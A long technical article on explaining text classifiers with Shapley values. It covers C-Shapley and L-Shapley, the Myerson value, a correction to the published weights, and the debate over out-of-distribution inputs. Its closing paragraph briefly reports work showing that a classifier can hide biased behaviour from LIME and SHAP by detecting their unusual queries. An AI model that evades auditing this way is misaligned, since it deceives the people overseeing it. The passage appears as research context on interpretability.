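# Explaining text models with connected word spans: C-Shapley and the problem of unnatural inputs

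## What does a Shapley explanation of a sentence ask of the model?

Connected Shapley, or C-Shapley, explains a text model's output by scoring how much each word of the input contributed to it. It computes these scores by running the model on short unbroken stretches of the text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* as a way to approximate the Shapley value with less computation. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. It is older and far more widely used than C-Shapley, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for explaining opaque models. C-Shapley differs from it mainly in which texts the model has to score.

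### Why "not" needs its neighbors

Researchers call such a score an attribution. The methods discussed here treat the model as a black box. A program sends in a text and reads off the probability of each class without looking at the model's internals, so the methods work on any classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a good example of why attributions are useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of unseen posts right, but the attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either topic.

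Chen and colleagues use a fragment of a movie review as their running example: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Their classifier labels it negative. How much did the word "not" contribute to that label?

Putting "not" in front of "heartwarming" turns praise into complaint. The obvious way to score "not" is to run the model on that word alone, but this misses the effect. The word has no sentiment of its own, so the output should be about the same as for an empty text, and "not" would wrongly get a score near zero.

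One could instead start from the full review and remove "not", leaving "It is heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." A model may well still label this negative because of the last three words. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 if either value is hidden, so removing one value at a time suggests that neither matters. They solve this by measuring how the output changes across every possible subset of the inputs.

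Three terms make this precise. A coalition is the set of words that stay in the text when the model runs. The value function v(S) is the model's score for the coalition S; Chen and colleagues use the log probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, here "negative". It is zero when the model is certain of that class and drops further below zero as the probability shrinks. The marginal contribution of a word to a coalition is the change in v when the word joins:

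v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A word's contribution can depend heavily on which other words are present, as these invented numbers show. Suppose a text consists only of "not heartwarming", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 50% for an empty text, 50% for "not", 10% for "heartwarming" and 80% for both words together. Adding "not" to the empty text contributes nothing, but adding it to "heartwarming" raises the log probability from −2.30 to −0.22, a contribution of 2.08. A single score for "not" requires a rule for combining these two figures.

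### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule credits each player with their average contribution over all orders of arrival. The players join one at a time, and each one's contribution is the change in the total when they join. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies the rule to a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labor. The landlord adds nothing if he arrives first, because nobody is there to work the field, and adds the whole crop if he arrives last. His value is the average over all the positions in which he could arrive. Similarly, "not" has little effect unless a word like "heartwarming" is already there.

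For the two-word text there are only two orders:

| Order | "not" adds | "heartwarming" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| "heartwarming" first | 2.08 | −1.61 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.04 | −0.57 |

So "not" gets a large positive score, meaning that it pushed the model toward "negative", and "heartwarming" gets a negative one. For a text of d words the same calculation reads:

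φ(i) = (1/d!) × the sum, over all d! orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of word i, and P is the set of words that come before i in the order. The order determines only when each word is added, and the words always appear in the text in their original sequence.

The nine words of the review have 362,880 orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. Take the coalition that consists of "It" and "heartwarming". Exactly these two words precede "not" in 2! × 6! = 1,440 orders (two ways to arrange the words before it, 720 ways to arrange the six after it), or one order in 252. Grouping the orders in this way gives an equivalent formula that runs over subsets:

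φ(i) = the sum, over all S without i, of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. Chen and colleagues write the same formula more simply, averaging the marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size and then averaging over the sizes. Every size therefore counts equally, however many coalitions it has.

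Why this average and not some other? The usual answer is a uniqueness theorem. Štrumbelj and Kononenko state it with four axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the full text and its score for the empty one; in the table, 1.04 and −0.57 sum to 0.47, which is exactly the gap between −0.22 and −0.69. By symmetry, two words that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a word that never changes anything. Additivity requires that if one adds two value functions together, the scores add too. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. (Terminology varies: Chen and colleagues use "additivity" for what most others call efficiency, and they list a somewhat different set of axioms.)

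The rule gives a sensible result on "1 OR 1". With both values hidden, the chance that the answer is 1 is three quarters, and revealing either value makes that answer certain. The Shapley value divides this gain in probability equally, so each value gets one eighth.

### What it means to remove a word

The theorem starts from a value function, which a text classifier does not have because it takes only whole texts. So whoever uses the theorem has to decide what the model receives when the word "is" is absent.

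Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating the removal of parts of the input. The methods differ in three choices: how to remove a part, which aspect of the model's behavior to measure, and how to summarize the results. The Shapley value determines only how to summarize the results.

There are three common ways to remove a word from a text. The first is to delete it and close the gap, so that the coalition of "It", "not" and "heartwarming" becomes "It not heartwarming". The second, which Chen and colleagues use in their experiments, is to pad the text by putting a blank token in place of each missing word, so that the remaining words keep their positions. The third is to fill the gaps with words from other texts, run the model many times with different fillings, and average the outputs.

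There is more than one way to do the averaging. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values through the model's expected output given the parts that remain, so the replacements for the missing parts should fit those that remain. Such replacements are hard to produce, so a common shortcut is to draw them without regard to what remains. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and words in a sentence are not.

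Each of these procedures defines a different v, and so a different Shapley value. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats "conditional", "interventional" and "baseline" Shapley values as separate quantities. Conditional values use replacements that fit the remaining words, interventional values use replacements drawn without regard to those words, and baseline values use one fixed substitute, as padding does.

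The choice of v can determine whether a feature gets any credit. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, of which the finished model used only three. The other seven scored zero with a fixed baseline, but got nonzero scores with averages over patients who shared the known values, because they were correlated with features the model used. The data was tabular, but the same reasoning applies to text. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. I would put it more mildly. The theorem picks out one way to share the credit once v is fixed, but it provides no basis for choosing v.

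The choice also affects what a score means. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a case where the explainer replaces a place name with other place names instead of deleting it. The sentence stays plausible, but the score now measures the effect of naming this place instead of another one, rather than the effect of naming a place at all.

### Too many texts, and strange ones

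Once we have chosen a way to remove words, calculating the exact Shapley value requires the model's output on every subset of the text's words, and each additional word doubles the number of subsets. The nine-word review has 512 subsets, counting the empty one, and a twenty-word text has 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. The movie reviews in Chen and colleagues' data set average 326 words, and the number of subsets of a 326-word review has 99 digits.

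The other difficulty is that some of these texts are unnatural. To score "not", the calculation compares "It heartwarming" with "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues point out that the latter rarely appears in real data and may make no sense to a person or to a model trained on real data. Such a text is called an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the texts in the model's training data. The model still returns a probability for it, and the calculation includes that probability in the average, although it is unclear whether the probability reflects how the model handles ordinary sentences.

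Most of the texts also have gaps. Of the review's 512 subsets, 466 have at least one word missing from the middle. This count somewhat overstates their influence, because the formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, and single words and the complete text have no gaps. But if one adds the words in random order and looks at the text after each addition, about seven in ten of those texts still have a gap.

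A gap does not always make a text odd. "It is entertaining" skips three words of the review and reads well, while "or entertaining. It" skips none and reads badly. How much gaps make inputs less natural is an empirical question that the example of "It not heartwarming" cannot settle.

### Sampling makes the calculation cheaper

Most practical methods deal with the number of subsets by looking at only some of them.

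Permutation sampling follows the order formula directly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a random order, keep the features that come before the target, fill in the others from a random instance, and run the model twice, once with the target's actual value and once without it. They repeat this many times and average the differences. The number of draws needed for a given precision depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of subsets, which makes the method feasible. They calculate that, in the worst case, each feature needs roughly 65,000 draws for 99% of the estimated changes in a probability to fall within 0.01 of the true value. In their experiments, about a thousand draws gave reasonably low errors.

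Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear regression in which each word is either present or absent. Each word's coefficient is its score. The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. In a nine-word text, a coalition of one word counts 35 times as much as a coalition of four. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression would return the exact Shapley values if it included every coalition rather than a sample.

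LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is broadly similar. It deletes random sets of words, runs the model on the remaining text, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to texts close to the original and uses only a limited number of words. But how to weight the texts is a matter of judgment, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the usual choices do not recover the Shapley value.

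These methods take much less computation than exact calculation, but *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* still estimates that explaining a single predicted token takes at least a couple of hundred model calls. Chen and colleagues warn that the estimates can vary a good deal from run to run when the number of model calls per text is small. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* aims to get better estimates from a limited number of calls.

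But all three methods choose coalitions without regard to whether the words are adjacent, so the model still receives strange texts. "It not heartwarming" is as likely to be drawn as any other coalition of its size in the same sampling scheme. A larger sample doesn't remove these texts, because it brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, which includes all of them.

C-Shapley instead runs the model only on coalitions that are spans, meaning sets of words that are contiguous in the original text. A text of d words has d(d + 1)/2 spans, so the review has 45, a ten-word text has 55 and a twenty-word text has 210. Of the 256 subsets of the review that contain "not", 21 are spans. These include "not heartwarming" but exclude "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues assume that "not" adds about as much to the shorter phrase as it would to the longer one.

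## How does scoring only connected word spans work?

C-Shapley shortens the Shapley sum in two steps. The first leaves out every word far from the target word. Chen and colleagues present the result as a separate method called L-Shapley, for "local". The second step also drops coalitions with a gap, which gives C-Shapley, for "connected". Chen and colleagues define "far" and "gap" precisely by treating the text as a graph.

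### Neighborhoods and spans

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. In a text, each word is a point linked to the words before and after it, so the graph is a line. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. In the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks.", "heartwarming" is at distance 1 from "not", and "entertaining" is at distance 3. A coalition is connected if you can get from any of its words to any other along the links without leaving it. On a line, a connected coalition is a span of consecutive words. The same definitions work for images, where the pixels form a grid.

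The neighborhood of order k around a word contains the word itself and every word within k positions of it. For "not" and k = 2, the neighborhood is "It is not heartwarming or".

L-Shapley is the ordinary Shapley value of the target word, calculated as if its neighborhood were the whole text. Every query leaves out the words outside that neighborhood. When L-Shapley of order 2 scores "not", the model's input never includes "sucks" or "entertaining", although Chen and colleagues name "heartwarming" and "entertaining" as the two most important companions of "not". L-Shapley needs order k = 3 to include both companions.

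C-Shapley keeps only those subsets that are spans and gives them different weights. With u for the number of words in a span U, the published definition is

φ_C(i) = the sum, over all spans U in the neighborhood that contain i, of 2 / [(u + 2)(u + 1)u] × [v(U) − v(U without i)]

For "not" at k = 2, a span can start at "It", "is" or "not" and end at "not", "heartwarming" or "or", which makes nine spans. L-Shapley uses all 16 subsets of these five words that contain "not". The table lists each span beside the L-Shapley coalitions that consist of that span and other words separated from it by a gap.

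| Span that C-Shapley uses | Further coalitions in L-Shapley |
|---|---|
| not | It not; not or; It not or |
| is not | is not or |
| not heartwarming | It not heartwarming |
| It is not | It is not or |
| not heartwarming or | It not heartwarming or |
| is not heartwarming | none |
| It is not heartwarming | none |
| is not heartwarming or | none |
| It is not heartwarming or | none |

The gap in model runs between L-Shapley and C-Shapley grows quickly with k. To score all d words of a text, L-Shapley needs about 2^(2k) × d runs, because each neighborhood has 2^(2k+1) subsets but neighboring words share half of them. For C-Shapley, Chen and colleagues give a number of runs of order k² × d. If each distinct input is counted only once, a word far from the ends needs (k + 1)² runs. C-Shapley therefore needs 9 runs per word at k = 2, compared with 16 for L-Shapley, and 25 at k = 4, compared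 with 256.

Short texts need fewer model runs because words near the ends have smaller neighborhoods. For the nine-word review at k = 2, C-Shapley runs the model on 60 different texts and L-Shapley on 96, while the exact Shapley value requires all 512.

### The Myerson value

Chen and colleagues use the Myerson value to justify letting the span "not heartwarming" stand in for "It not heartwarming". The economist Roger Myerson introduced this value in 1977 for games in which players can cooperate only through links. If a coalition splits into groups with no links between them, the groups cannot coordinate, so Myerson sets the coalition's value to the sum of what the groups achieve on their own. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game.

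In a text, this means that the model's score for a coalition with gaps is replaced by the sum of the scores of its pieces. The coalition "It heartwarming" is worth v(It) + v(heartwarming), and "It not heartwarming" is worth v(It) + v(not heartwarming). The contribution of "not" is the difference between these two:

[v(It) + v(not heartwarming)] − [v(It) + v(heartwarming)] = v(not heartwarming) − v(heartwarming)

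If the scores of separated pieces add, the separate word "It" cancels out and the model never needs to run on "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues state that C-Shapley is exactly the Myerson value when the neighborhood covers the whole text.

Using a log probability for v creates two complications, one of which is easy to fix. Summing over pieces only makes sense if the empty text scores zero, but a classifier gives some probability to "negative" even for an empty text. We therefore first have to subtract the empty text's score from all the others. Otherwise, adding two neutral pieces would count that score twice.

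The other complication is that log probabilities have a ceiling. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 50% for the empty text and 80% for each of two separate pieces. Each piece then adds 0.47 to the log probability. If their effects add, the two together gain 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 128%. So additivity cannot hold exactly for pieces like these in any model. Log odds have no ceiling. Each piece would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, and if their effects add, both together would raise them to 16:1, a probability of 94%.

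Additivity is also a choice, and game theorists have used other rules, including one that gives every disconnected coalition a value of zero. Skibski, Michalak and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, compared the two rules on a network of 36 people connected with the September 11 attacks, to find its key members. They gave each person a weight to represent what investigators knew about them, and shuffled the weights at random. Under the zero rule, the top six changed in only 3% of 600 shuffles, because the ranking depended mostly on who held the network together. Under the Myerson value, the top six changed more than 80% of the time. Myerson's rule seems better for text, because every word with neighbors on both sides connects the words before it to those after it, and the zero rule would give words a lot of credit for that position.

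### Where the weights come from

The weights in C-Shapley come from imagining that words arrive in random order. When "not" arrives, its connected group is the unbroken run it forms with words already there. Under Myerson's rule, the contribution of "not" depends only on this group, so the weight of a span should be the probability that it is the group "not" completes.

The span "not heartwarming" is the group only when "heartwarming" arrives before "not" and the two words just outside the span, "is" and "or", arrive after "not". The other five words of the review make no difference. The four relevant words can arrive in 24 equally likely orders. In two of these, "heartwarming" comes first, "not" comes second, and "is" and "or" follow in either order. The weight is therefore 2/24, or 1/12.

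The same reasoning works for any span. Call the words just outside it its boundary words, and let b be their number. The other u − 1 words of the span have to come first, in any order, then the target, and then the b boundary words, in any order. The probability is

(u − 1)! × b! / (u + b)!

Skibski and colleagues derive this expression for graphs of any shape, and *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) uses it in a closed formula for the Myerson value.

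A span in the middle of a text has two boundary words, so b = 2 and the expression simplifies to 2 / [(u + 2)(u + 1)u], the weight Chen and colleagues give.

One can also derive the weights by regrouping the terms of L-Shapley, as Chen and colleagues do in their proof. In a five-word neighborhood, L-Shapley gives "not" alone a weight of 1/5, "It not" and "not or" 1/20 each, and "It not or" 1/30. In all four coalitions, the connected span containing the target is just "not". Their weights add up to 1/3, the C-Shapley weight for a span of one word with two boundary words. C-Shapley therefore assigns the weight of the gapped coalitions to the span around the target.

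### The printed weights are too small at the edges

A span that reaches the first or last word of the text has only one boundary word, and the complete text has none. The printed formula uses b = 2 in these cases too. The general expression gives different weights:

- for b = 2, 2 / [(u + 2)(u + 1)u], as printed
- for b = 1, 1 / [(u + 1)u]
- for b = 0, 1/u

The slip is in the proof, where Chen and colleagues count the coalitions that share a connected group. They draw the remaining members from d − u − 2 words, which assumes there are always exactly two words to exclude.

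Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, published a correction in an appendix to their own method for explaining models that work on graphs. Their example is a line of three nodes. For a node at one end, the printed formula gives weights of 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30 to the three spans that contain it, while the correct weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. (Their general formula has a small misprint, with the number of boundary links where its factorial should be. For text this makes no difference, because the number is never more than two.)

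This matters even in the middle of a long document, because each neighborhood has ends of its own. L-Shapley treats the neighborhood as the whole text, and the proof for C-Shapley measures C-Shapley's distance from L-Shapley on the same neighborhood, so the boundary words have to be counted inside the neighborhood as well. At k = 1, a word in the middle of a text has four spans. The printed weights are 1/3 for the word alone, 1/12 for each of the two pairs and 1/30 for all three words, which sum to 8/15. The corrected weights are 1/3 for the word alone, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for all three words, which sum to 1.

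The next table does the same calculation for "not" at k = 2.

| Spans | u | b | Printed weight of each | Corrected weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| is not; not heartwarming | 2 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| is not heartwarming | 3 | 2 | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| It is not; not heartwarming or | 3 | 1 | 1/30 | 1/12 |
| It is not heartwarming; is not heartwarming or | 4 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/20 |
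| It is not heartwarming or | 5 | 0 | 1/105 | 1/5 |
| Sum over all nine spans | | | 9/14 | 1 |

The printed formula underweights the longest span the most. That span's corrected weight is 21 times the printed one, so the query that gives the model the most context barely affects the score under the printed formula.

More charitably, the boundary words can be read as those of the full text. The printed weights are then correct for spans away from the ends of the text, and the missing 7/15 at k = 1 is the weight of connected groups that extend beyond the neighborhood, which the method leaves out. But the weights no longer form an average, and they are still wrong for spans that reach the ends of the text. For the first word, they sum to less than one half no matter how long the text is or how large k is.

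The README of the released code, Jianbo-Lab's *LCShapley*, does not mention a correction. The error probably did not affect the published experiments, because Chen and colleagues used a regression-based version of C-Shapley that does not use these weights. However, anyone who implements the method from its definition needs the corrected weights.

### A three-word example

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. The text is "is not good", and v measures how strongly the model favors "negative", where v is zero for the empty text.

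| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| is | 0 |
| not | 0.2 |
| good | −1 |
| is not | 0.2 |
| not good | 1 |
| is good | −2 |
| is not good | 1 |

The word "not" contributes 0.2 when it arrives first, 0.2 when only "is" is there, and 2 when only "good" is there. If it arrives last, it turns "is good" into "is not good" and contributes 3. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its Shapley value is

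0.2/3 + 0.2/6 + 2/6 + 3/3 = 1.43

The Myerson value changes one number, the score of "is good". The two words are not neighbors in the original text, so their score becomes v(is) + v(good) = −1 instead of −2. The last contribution of "not" therefore drops from 3 to 2, and the score of "not" falls to 1.10.

The printed C-Shapley formula at k = 2 uses the same contributions (0.2, 0.2, 2 and 3) but weights them by 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/30, which gives 0.35. The table also includes a fourth variant, which uses the corrected weights and still runs the model on "is good".

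| Word | Shapley | Myerson | Printed weights | Corrected weights, with "is good" queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| not | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| good | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.33 |

The Shapley and Myerson scores each sum to 1, the gap between the full text and the empty one. The scores from the printed weights sum to only 0.11. Multiplying them by a constant would not fix them, because their proportions are also wrong. "Not" matters 11 times as much as "good" under the Myerson value, but only about one and a half times as much under the printed formula.

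In the last column, the scores add up to too much even with correct weights. The weights are based on additivity, which requires "is good" to score −1, but the model gives it −2. The calculation for "not" uses the model's score, while the calculation for "good" doesn't use "is good". Getting the Myerson value therefore requires both correcting the weights and replacing the score of the gapped text with the sum of its pieces' scores.

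The example also illustrates the property Myerson called fairness, which requires that cutting a link change the scores of the two words it joins by the same amount. His value is the only one that satisfies both fairness and a version of efficiency for each connected group. Cutting the link between "not" and "good" splits the text into "is not" and "good" and lowers both words' scores by 0.90, to 0.20 for "not" and −1.00 for "good".

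Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is a sensible requirement for explanations. They argue that separating "quite" from "good" leaves "quite" as a neutral word that should lose most of its credit, while "good" is still positive and should keep most of its credit. They therefore use another value from game theory. Their objection has some merit, and it applies to C-Shapley to the extent that C-Shapley approximates the Myerson value.

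### The gap that the target word leaves

C-Shapley sometimes has to score word sets that aren't connected spans, as the phrase "is good" illustrates. Chen and colleagues describe the method as equivalent, for text, to evaluating only n-grams (spans of n words) near the target word. But the definition compares each span with the same span minus the target, which leaves a gap unless the target is at one end of the span.

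For "not" at k = 2, removing the word from the nine spans leaves the empty text once and a proper span four times: "is", "heartwarming", "It is" and "heartwarming or". The other four results have a hole where "not" used to be:

- is heartwarming
- It is heartwarming
- is heartwarming or
- It is heartwarming or

With the corrected weights, a third of the total weight rests on comparisons that use texts with a gap, whatever the value of k. The target leaves a gap whenever both of its immediate neighbors come before it in the random order, which happens one time in three. These texts also account for the k² in the number of model runs. A text of d words has only about (2k + 1) × d spans of up to 2k + 1 words, and all the remaining runs are on texts with one word missing from the middle.

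Such a text is missing only one word, which disrupts it much less than keeping only scattered words from all over a review. "It is heartwarming" happens to be a good sentence. But if the program replaces the missing word with a blank token instead of deleting it, the model receives "It is [blank] heartwarming", which nobody would write.

One way to avoid the gaps is to take the Myerson assumption at its word and never run the model on "is heartwarming" at all. The program adds v(is) and v(heartwarming) instead, and it already has both numbers. Skibski and colleagues organize the whole calculation along these lines. Their algorithm goes through the connected coalitions one by one. Each coalition S, with u members and b boundary members, increases the score of every member by

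(u − 1)! × b! / (u + b)! × v(S)

and reduces the score of every boundary member by

u! × (b − 1)! / (u + b)! × v(S)

The first amount reflects the orders in which the member completes S. The second reflects the orders in which S is already complete when the boundary member arrives and joins it to a larger group. In the three-word example, the four spans that contain "not" contribute 0.60 to its score. "Not" is the boundary word for the span "good", which has a value of −1 and a factor of 1/2, so subtracting their product adds 0.50. The span "is" changes nothing. The total is 1.10, as before, without a query for "is good".

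This version also needs fewer model runs. At k = 2, the nine-word review takes 36 runs, including one on the empty text, compared with 60 for the definition as written. Dropping the neighborhood and using every span would take 46 runs for this review but about 53,000 for a 326-word review, so long texts still need a limit on k. However, avoiding the gaps makes the result depend more heavily on additivity. If the model's output for "is good" is very different from what it gives for "is" and "good" apart, as in the example, the Myerson score will not reflect the difference.

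### The regression version

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues instead ran the model on every span up to a fixed length. They then fitted a linear model to the results, as KernelSHAP does, with each span as one observation. This method never removes the word being scored from the middle of a span, so no query has a gap.

The experiments allowed every explanation method four model runs per word of text. The regression can therefore include all spans of one to four words, since a long text has about as many spans of each length as it has words. The nine-word review has 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30 such spans. Under the same limit, L-Shapley can only use k = 1, so it includes just the two adjacent words.

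The result differs from the weighted sum that defines C-Shapley, although Chen and colleagues call it an estimate of C-Shapley. KernelSHAP is guaranteed to return Shapley values only when the regression uses all coalitions or a representative sample of them, and spans alone are neither. In the three-word example, a fit to the spans of one and two words gives "not" a score of 0.65, well below its Shapley value of 1.43 and its Myerson value of 1.10. The fitted scores are a compromise because no sum of two fixed word scores can match "not" at 0.2, "good" at −1, and "not good" at 1.

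The KernelSHAP weights make this worse in long texts. In a text of d words, they give a two-word coalition 1/(d − 2) of the weight of a single word. When all coalitions are used, the larger number of pairs makes up for their lower weight, but a text has only d − 1 pairs of adjacent words. In a 326-word review, "not heartwarming" would count 1/324 as much as "not" alone, and longer spans would count far less still. The fitted score of "not" would be very close to v(not), and the method would lose the interaction between "not" and "heartwarming" that motivated using spans.

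It is unclear whether this affected the experiments. Chen and colleagues' printed solution for the regression omits the weights in one of the two places where weighted least squares requires them. If used as printed, the formula would give each word in a long text a score roughly proportional to the sum of v over all the short spans that contain it. This score takes longer phrases into account, but it isn't a weighted least-squares fit and doesn't approximate either the Shapley value or the Myerson value.

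## Are short word spans more natural inputs than sentences with gaps?

C-Shapley is meant to save model runs and to keep strange texts out of the calculation. Chen and colleagues assume that a model handles "not heartwarming" more sensibly than "It not heartwarming", but none of their experiments tests this. The assumption matters only if strange texts spoil an explanation, and some researchers dispute that they do.

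### Why the answer to an odd text can be arbitrary

When removing a few words from a text lowers a model's confidence, a common worry is that we can't tell whether the words carried information or the model responds badly to an unfamiliar kind of text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this worry unconvincing. They argue that, for a given trained model, the missing words are clearly the cause because nothing else changed.

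Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the training data do little to determine a model's output for texts unlike those it was trained on. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are mostly right for familiar kinds of text. Its outputs for other texts depend more on the random numbers it started from, the order of the training examples and the developers' settings. Most people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call an attribution "socially misaligned" if it partly shows the effect of a random seed.

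They illustrate this with BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. In their example, BERT is trained to label the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a program replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word, and compares the two outputs. But the mask token isn't in the dictionary, so the training data never determined the model's output for it, even though every score depends on that output.

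Similarly, two copies of a classifier trained from different seeds might agree on every ordinary review but disagree about the fragment "It not heartwarming". They would then get different Shapley values for the same review.

### Five ways to remove a word

How much accuracy a model loses when tokens (words or parts of words) are removed depends partly on the method of removal. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a piece of a movie review is positive or negative. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Because all five methods removed the same tokens, a difference in accuracy should reflect the method rather than the lost information.

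| Method | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The remaining tokens in their original positions; the model ignores the others | One of the two best methods |
| Mask token | A mask symbol in place of each removed token | One of the two best methods |
| Deletion | The remaining tokens with the gaps closed | Worse than the two best methods; for example, up to 4.7 points below the attention mask with RoBERTa on SST-2 |
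| Zero vector | Zeros in place of each removed token's numerical representation | Worse than the two best methods; for example, up to 10.5 points below the mask token with BERT on SST-2 |
| Averaging over fillings | Many versions with words supplied by a language model | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

The last row is not a fair comparison. The other four methods were scored on the majority prediction across ten different random sets of tokens removed from each text. Averaging, in the last row, was so slow that it was scored on only one set. A majority vote usually raises accuracy, so some of the 10-point gap may come from this difference in procedure.

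The difference between deletion and the attention mask is more informative. The model processes the same tokens in both cases, but deletion changes their positions, so words that were far apart become neighbors. A span avoids this problem because its words stay the same distance apart. This result comes closest to supporting C-Shapley, but all the removals were random, so the experiment did not test spans specifically.

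Researchers disagree about which method of removing words gives natural text. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applies KernelSHAP to models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Delaunay prefers deleting words to masking them, arguing that deletion keeps the text natural, whereas many current models had no mask token in their initial training. But deletion also produces "It not heartwarming", which Chen and colleagues use as an example of unnatural text.

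### Training on texts with missing words

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding reduced texts to the training data. They copy every training example, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, and leave the label unchanged. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The drop ranged from zero on FEVER, a fact-checking task, to 1.5 points on Evidence Inference, which concerns clinical trials.

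In return, accuracy on reduced texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The training also changed which explanations looked good. For each SNLI example, the researchers searched at random for small sets of words that preserved the model's confidence. On average, confidence on the best sets was 1.5 points higher than on the complete text in ordinary models, but 15.4 points lower in the retrained models. Much of an ordinary model's confidence when given a few selected words therefore seems to come from not having been trained on such texts.

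Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. BERT-like models normally learn with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, but explanation methods may mask any share of the text. The researchers therefore masked a random 0% to 100% of tokens in half of each training batch, and tested the approach on 16 data sets. They also used a statistical test to check whether a masked text produces unusual activity inside the model. With this training, attribution methods that mask words became consistently more faithful.

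Retraining can make both spans and texts with gaps normal inputs for a model. If a developer has already done this for texts with gaps, C-Shapley's only remaining advantage is that it needs less computation. But retraining produces a different model, so it does not help an outside auditor who has to explain a finished classifier.

### The case for using odd inputs anyway

Some researchers think an explanation should include inputs that never occur. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, you set it yourself and leave the others unchanged, even if the combination makes no sense in the outside world.

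In their example, a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data, with both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and the Shapley value divides this 1/2 between them. If the program fills in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones, each input gets 1/4, because knowing the second reveals the first. If it ignores the known inputs when filling in missing ones, the first input gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. This second split matches how the model works, but computing it requires running the model on unequal inputs, which never occur in the data.

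In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen (not the Jianbo Chen who proposed C-Shapley), Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with replacements drawn without regard to the known features. A rejected applicant would therefore find that ranking more useful.

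Their other example gave the opposite result. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover those 40 from a trained model. Using replacements that fit the known values recovered more of the right genes, because it spread credit over genes that vary together. Chen, Janizek and colleagues still consider the first approach best for most explanations of models. Sarpong and Commey contrast this view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who wrote about risk management and warned that running a model on impossible combinations can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

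The experiments that favored unnatural inputs used linear models. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every input, so its output for an impossible input is a good guide to how it handles possible ones. This isn't guaranteed for a neural text classifier, which could follow one rule for ordinary reviews and behave quite differently on fragments.

Someone could even build such a classifier on purpose. Delaunay cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that a classifier can hide biased behavior from LIME and SHAP because these methods query it with unusual inputs. Restricting the queries to short spans would offer little protection, because a program can easily recognize a four-word review.

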